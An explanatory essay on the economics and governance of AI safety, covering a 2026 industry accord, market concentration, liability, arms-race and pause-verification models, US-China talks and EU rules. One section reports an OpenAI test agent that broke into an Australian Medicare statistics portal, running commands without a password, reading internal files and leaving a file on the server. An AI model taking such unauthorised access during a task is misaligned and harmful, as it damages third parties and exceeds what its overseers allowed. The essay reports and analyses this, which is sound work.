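On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

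Having few parties must have made the accord easier to reach. The signatories include the five largest American developers and their main chip supplier, and six executives can meet in one room. A similar accord among sixty companies would have taken longer and probably left some out.

The companies' agreement owes at least as much to how little the commitments require. Models of treaties predict that an undemanding agreement will attract more members, and this one doesn't require any company to delay a product or spend a stated amount. The companies may also have hoped that a voluntary accord would make binding laws less likely. The accord is poor evidence that the same six could agree on a limit that would hurt their business, because nobody has tried to get them to do so.

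Its effect depends on the auditors. A company that knows an outsider will read its test results may test more carefully, and rivals who trust the audits have less reason to fear that others are cheating. But the auditors have no common measure. Pistillo and colleagues want a government body to write a minimum standard for reporting how much research and decision-making companies have handed over to AI. Common definitions of safety spending would also give auditors a shared measure.

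### Objections to a concentrated industry

Vipra and Korinek see safety risks in both competition and market dominance. Competition can encourage developers to cut corners, while a dominant company can gather resources faster, build more powerful models sooner, and have less reason to be careful.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged and kept all their chips. The concentration index for the five developers' computing power would rise from 0.22 to 0.26, and there would be one fewer rival. But the merged company would have 29 percent of the group's computing power, only 1 percentage point more than OpenAI, whereas OpenAI now leads Google DeepMind by about 3 points. In a model where leaders are careful only when they are well ahead, this merger could make the race more dangerous. Anthropic's lease of SpaceXAI's chips already moves some way in that direction without reducing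 the number of companies.

They also warn about single points of failure. If companies throughout the economy build on one model, they inherit its errors, and an attacker who tampers with its training data can reach all of them. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone is affected. If four independent models each have a quarter of the users, there is almost a 4 percent chance that somebody is affected, but only a one in a hundred million chance that everyone is. The average harm is the same in both cases if harm grows in proportion to the number of users affected. It is lower with four models if one failure that affects everyone does more harm than four separate failures that each affect a quarter of users.

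That advantage depends on the models failing independently. Developers who use similar data, methods and chips may make the same mistakes, and four models with the same flaw are little more resilient than one. Regulators who want resilience should therefore consider how much the models differ as well as how many there are.

Political influence is perhaps the strongest objection, because the own-share rule also applies to lobbying. A company with a larger market share has more reason to pay for precautions, but also more reason to lobby against laws that require them. Suppose a safety law would cost the industry $10 billion. A company with half the market would save $5 billion by defeating the law, so it has good reason to fund the campaign alone. Ten equal companies would save $1 billion each and might leave the lobbying to one another. Vipra and Korinek recommend regulating before the companies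 become powerful enough to prevent it.

Rivals with different interests can offset some of this, as DuPont did when it expected to profit from the CFC ban. Fewer companies are also easier to supervise. The net effect probably depends on whether a government sets the rules while the companies still disagree about them.

### Getting the benefits without a merger

A direct agreement between developers to slow down would have legal problems, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output. A promise to release fewer or weaker models could look like such an agreement. Fear of an antitrust case is another possible reason why the accord contains nothing about speed. The law is useful here, since companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to delay products and raise prices.

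Governments can avoid the problem by setting the limit themselves or by explicitly permitting an agreement under public supervision. If independent evaluators checked compliance, the companies would not have to exchange their plans. Joint safety research raises less concern under competition law because the companies still compete on what they sell.

An insurance pool could pay for that research. Suppose five equal developers insure one another against claims for harm caused by their models. A new testing method would cost $50 million and reduce the expected claims against the five by a total of $100 million. A single developer wouldn't pay for the method because it would save only $20 million on its own claims, but the pool would because it would save the full $100 million. The pool could also require every member to use the method, which a single developer could not do.

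Other industries have parts of this arrangement. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. American nuclear operators must all contribute to a common fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in the others' safety, much as it would after a merger, but the companies stay separate.

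Like any insurer, the pool would have to charge careless members more. Otherwise a developer that caused $100 million in claims would pay only a fifth of them. Members might also set terms that a new competitor couldn't meet, so somebody independent would have to decide who could join.

A pool, like a single company, would ignore most of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe, because it counts only the claims that victims can bring and that it has the money to pay. It might still fund research that helps prevent one, because tests for ordinary failures can reveal some causes of larger ones. Governments would have to pay for research on dangers that produce no claims until it is too late, or require the companies to do it.

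## AI harm across borders and what governments do about it

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental AI agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into an Australian government website. The damage was small, but Australia had no say in how the American company ran its tests.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The AI agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password. It read internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server.

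| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its server |
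| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The Australian government therefore heard nothing about the breach for 83 days, including at least 29 days after OpenAI had found it. Officials then took another nine days to inform the government's most senior leaders.

BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as saying that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records. The known costs fell mainly on the Australian agencies that had to investigate the breach and secure the server, and therefore on taxpayers, while OpenAI suffered some embarrassment.

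OpenAI could have prevented the breach by confining its agent, and Services Australia could have prevented it by fixing its server. Both precautions were probably worth taking, since confining the agent would have protected every website it might visit and fixing the server would have protected that one website from every intruder. But most of the benefit of confining the agent would have gone to strangers to the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

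### What Australia could do about it

Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive. The government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Criminal law does not suit the case well, because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend.

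Australia could also sue for the cost of the clean-up, but that sum is probably too small to change how OpenAI runs its tests. OpenAI does business in Australia, so a court there would have assets to seize, but a country where the developer has no assets would need an American court to enforce its judgment. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages but generally refuse to collect foreign fines.

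Liability also works only if the victim finds out about the harm. If disclosing a breach would cost a developer $10 million in claims, and the victim has a 20 percent chance of discovering it anyway, staying silent costs $2 million on average. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million, on top of the claims, before disclosure became cheaper. Without a duty to report, heavier liability could lead companies to hide breaches as well as take more care to prevent them.

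Governments have occasionally held each other responsible for private companies' pollution. In 1938 a tribunal ordered Canada to pay for damage that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had done to farms in Washington State, and in 1941 it set rules for how the smelter could operate. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and no comparable agreement covers AI.

### Who gets the profit and who bears the harm

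A government that hosts a large AI developer has two reasons to require too few precautions. Most of the harm may fall abroad, and much of the cost of preventing it falls at home, on the company's owners and staff and on tax revenue. Suppose a precaution costs an American developer $100 million and prevents $500 million of harm, a tenth of it in the United States. The world gains $400 million overall, but the United States loses $50 million because it bears the $100 million cost and avoids only $50 million of harm.

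A country without developers has the opposite bias. If it bears 5 percent of the same harm, the precaution saves it $25 million and costs it nothing, so it would want the precaution even at a total cost of $1 billion, twice the harm prevented. So neither government's position is a good guide to how much precaution is worthwhile. In practice the difference is smaller, because foreign customers bear part of the burden through higher prices and later releases.

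A country without AI developers usually has little to bargain with. If it buys 1 percent of a company's services, it can threaten only 1 percent of the company's revenue, and carrying out the threat would deprive its own people of the product. The company's home government may also take the company's side. Cyprus Mail notes that the US government had already criticised Australia for its rules on social media companies.

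Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might still supply some AI safety for everyone, as a "privileged group" in Olson's sense. A large country could enforce standards for its own protection, and others would benefit. This is plausible for precautions that cost little relative to the harm they prevent. The United States has about a quarter of the world's income, so if harm fell in proportion to income, it would gain from any precaution that prevented more than $4 of harm per dollar spent. Together with China, which has about 17 percent, it would bear roughly two-fifths of the harm. But the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, so an agreement between them could still neglect most of those at risk.

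Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately may make the race worse. The American experience with CFCs is a poor guide here because no country expected to dominate the others by producing CFCs first.

### A race between two states

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the fear of catastrophe may not slow such a race at all. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize worth *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets none of the prize, so the expected payoffs are:

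- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the state that deploys first;
- −(1 − π)*D* for the other state.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which is π*V* − *I*. Each state therefore prefers to go first whenever the prize, *V*, is worth more than *I*/π, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion, deployment costs $80 billion, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state $1 trillion. Going first has an expected value of −$120 billion, and going second −$200 billion. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather go first than second. If the catastrophe cost ten times as much, the figures would be −$1,920 billion and −$2,000 billion, and going first would still be better by $80 billion.

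Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting to lose the "suicide region". Here it runs from $100 billion to $350 billion. A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only for a prize of at least $600 billion. Tan is right that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In this model, it widens because the states deploy in the same circumstances as before but expect to lose in more of them.

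### Does the loss really cancel?

The calculation compares going first with going second. But a state that waits does not necessarily go second, because its rival might wait too. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state holds back, and suppose that both get nothing if neither deploys. Waiting then carries only a fraction *q* of the expected loss, and a state prefers to wait when

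(1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D* > π*V* − *I*.

With the same invented figures, the loss needed to make a state wait is:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Catastrophe must cost each state more than |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | No loss is large enough |
| 90 percent | $4 trillion |
| 50 percent | $800 billion |
| 0 | $400 billion |

The loss cancels exactly only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy. Even a 10 percent chance of mutual restraint makes a very large catastrophe a deterrent. Tan recognises the case in the last row and uses it to describe a nuclear standoff. In that case, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so the harm war would cause discourages a first strike.

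This also helps explain why Tan disagrees with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a severe enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that they study states deciding whether to begin a race, whereas he studies states already in one, which assume their rival will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about what each government expects the other to do, and inspections or a treaty might change those expectations.

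The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose the rival will certainly deploy but needs another year, and safety research during that year raises the chance of a safe system from 80 to 85 percent. Waiting would then reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, which would be worthwhile if a catastrophe cost more than $1.6 trillion. Tan assumes that safety improves with time but holds it fixed when comparing the two payoffs.

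Distrust has the opposite effect. If a state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the advantage of going first rises from $80 billion to $180 billion, and the worse the potential catastrophe, the larger that advantage. If two governments each believed they were the more careful one, both would hurry, though at least one would be wrong.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 42 percent of it would raise the threshold for deployment to the planner's $600 billion. The second is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan's formula sets the deposit at twice the loss to one state, or $2 trillion, which he admits nobody could pay. But the formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe.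 If the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan describes, $400 billion would be enough. That is still an enormous sum, and two sovereign states would have to trust somebody to hold it.

### Checking that a rival has paused

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could sustain a pause if either might secretly resume work. In this scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

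Without an agreement, safety rules in the leading country can increase worldwide risk. In Gan's example, if there is no foreign rival, a limit on monthly risk reduces the danger posed by the leader's own developers from 75 to 65 percent. If a rival is racing the leader, the same limit raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race, when both countries have dangerous systems.

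In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. The visible gap between them stays the same. But each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause catches up faster. Gan works out whether monitoring can prevent this, using invented payoffs:

1. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time.
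2. If the other country detects the programme in time, it resumes its own research and the cheat gets 1.0.
3. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
4. The pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the same chance of timely detection.

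| Months into the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than continue the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also do the same verified safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. A two-month delay in restarting research after an alarm shortens the pause to month 10.9.

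Close rivals have more trouble cooperating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even at the start, which is too quickly for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. The earlier models mostly suggest that equal stakes or fewer parties help countries cooperate, but two nearly level parties have less time to react to each other.

These dates are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on Gan's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still finishes first. The benefit of pausing depends just as much on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. A 24-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent if it can, but leaves the risk at 79 percent if the other country carries on.

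Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but they would also need to detect research that makes existing chips more useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers this problem. Inspectors could monitor the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can currently advance the frontier. Monitoring those people will reveal less as AI takes over more of the research.

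Nuclear treaties offer a precedent for inspections, but not for agreements that last. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set detailed limits and procedures for checking compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that START's successor, New START, was extended for five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, accusing the United States of non-compliance.

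### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two largest AI producers, have begun to talk. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would develop a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as saying the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". In Gan's model, a longer lead gives the leading country more time to respond to cheating. But if the leader would also gain more from an open race, the follower gains less from an agreement and has more reason to cheat.

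The US and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit later that month, the White House announced further meetings and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

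The channel between Washington and Beijing addresses harm that one country's AI causes in the other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by Washington, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a government can only report incidents it knows about, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. The channel also does not help other countries, such as Australia. China's foreign ministry said it would continue the bilateral talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

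On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would make it easier for each country to find dangerous faults, but it would not oblige either to hold back a model that failed the tests.

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the US had tightened its restrictions on technology exports to China. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, which would help sustain a pause. The slowdown may also make China less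 willing to agree to a pause.

Bessent said the two leaders agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The pledge concerns shared harm but would be hard to verify. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not discussed what those would be, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

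The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the Chinese and US governments had confirmed a second formal dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting went ahead.

### European rules for models built abroad

The European Union has more leverage than Australia because developers want access to its much larger market. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold there, wherever the developer built them. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

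These rules mainly address harm to Europeans. But if a developer makes one safer model for everyone instead of a separate European version, other countries can free-ride on the Commission's enforcement.

A developer can avoid most of these duties by keeping a model out of the EU, but a worldwide catastrophe caused by that model would still affect the EU. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agent was internal, so a similar law in Australia might not have covered the breach.

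Europeans will also find it easier to claim compensation. For products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, EU rules treat software as a product and let people who are harmed claim against an importer or representative in the EU when the manufacturer is outside it. The rules cover individuals' injuries and damage to their property or data, but not a government agency's costs for investigating a break-in.

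### Research that rivals can share

In April 2025 more than a hundred people from eleven countries, including American and Chinese researchers, met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies areas where rivals could cooperate, as competing aircraft makers do when they share safety information.

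The document addresses shared knowledge. People from rival countries could easily support it because it doesn't commit any government to spend money or limit a developer. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances capabilities, so a government may hesitate to share it with a rival. They distinguish public goods from "club goods", which many can use at once but whose owner can exclude others. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe is always a public good because no government can be excluded from it, while a testing method becomes one only if its owner publishes it.

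Methods for inspecting data centres and detecting hidden training runs seem especially worth sharing, because each country benefits when the other can check its compliance more easily.
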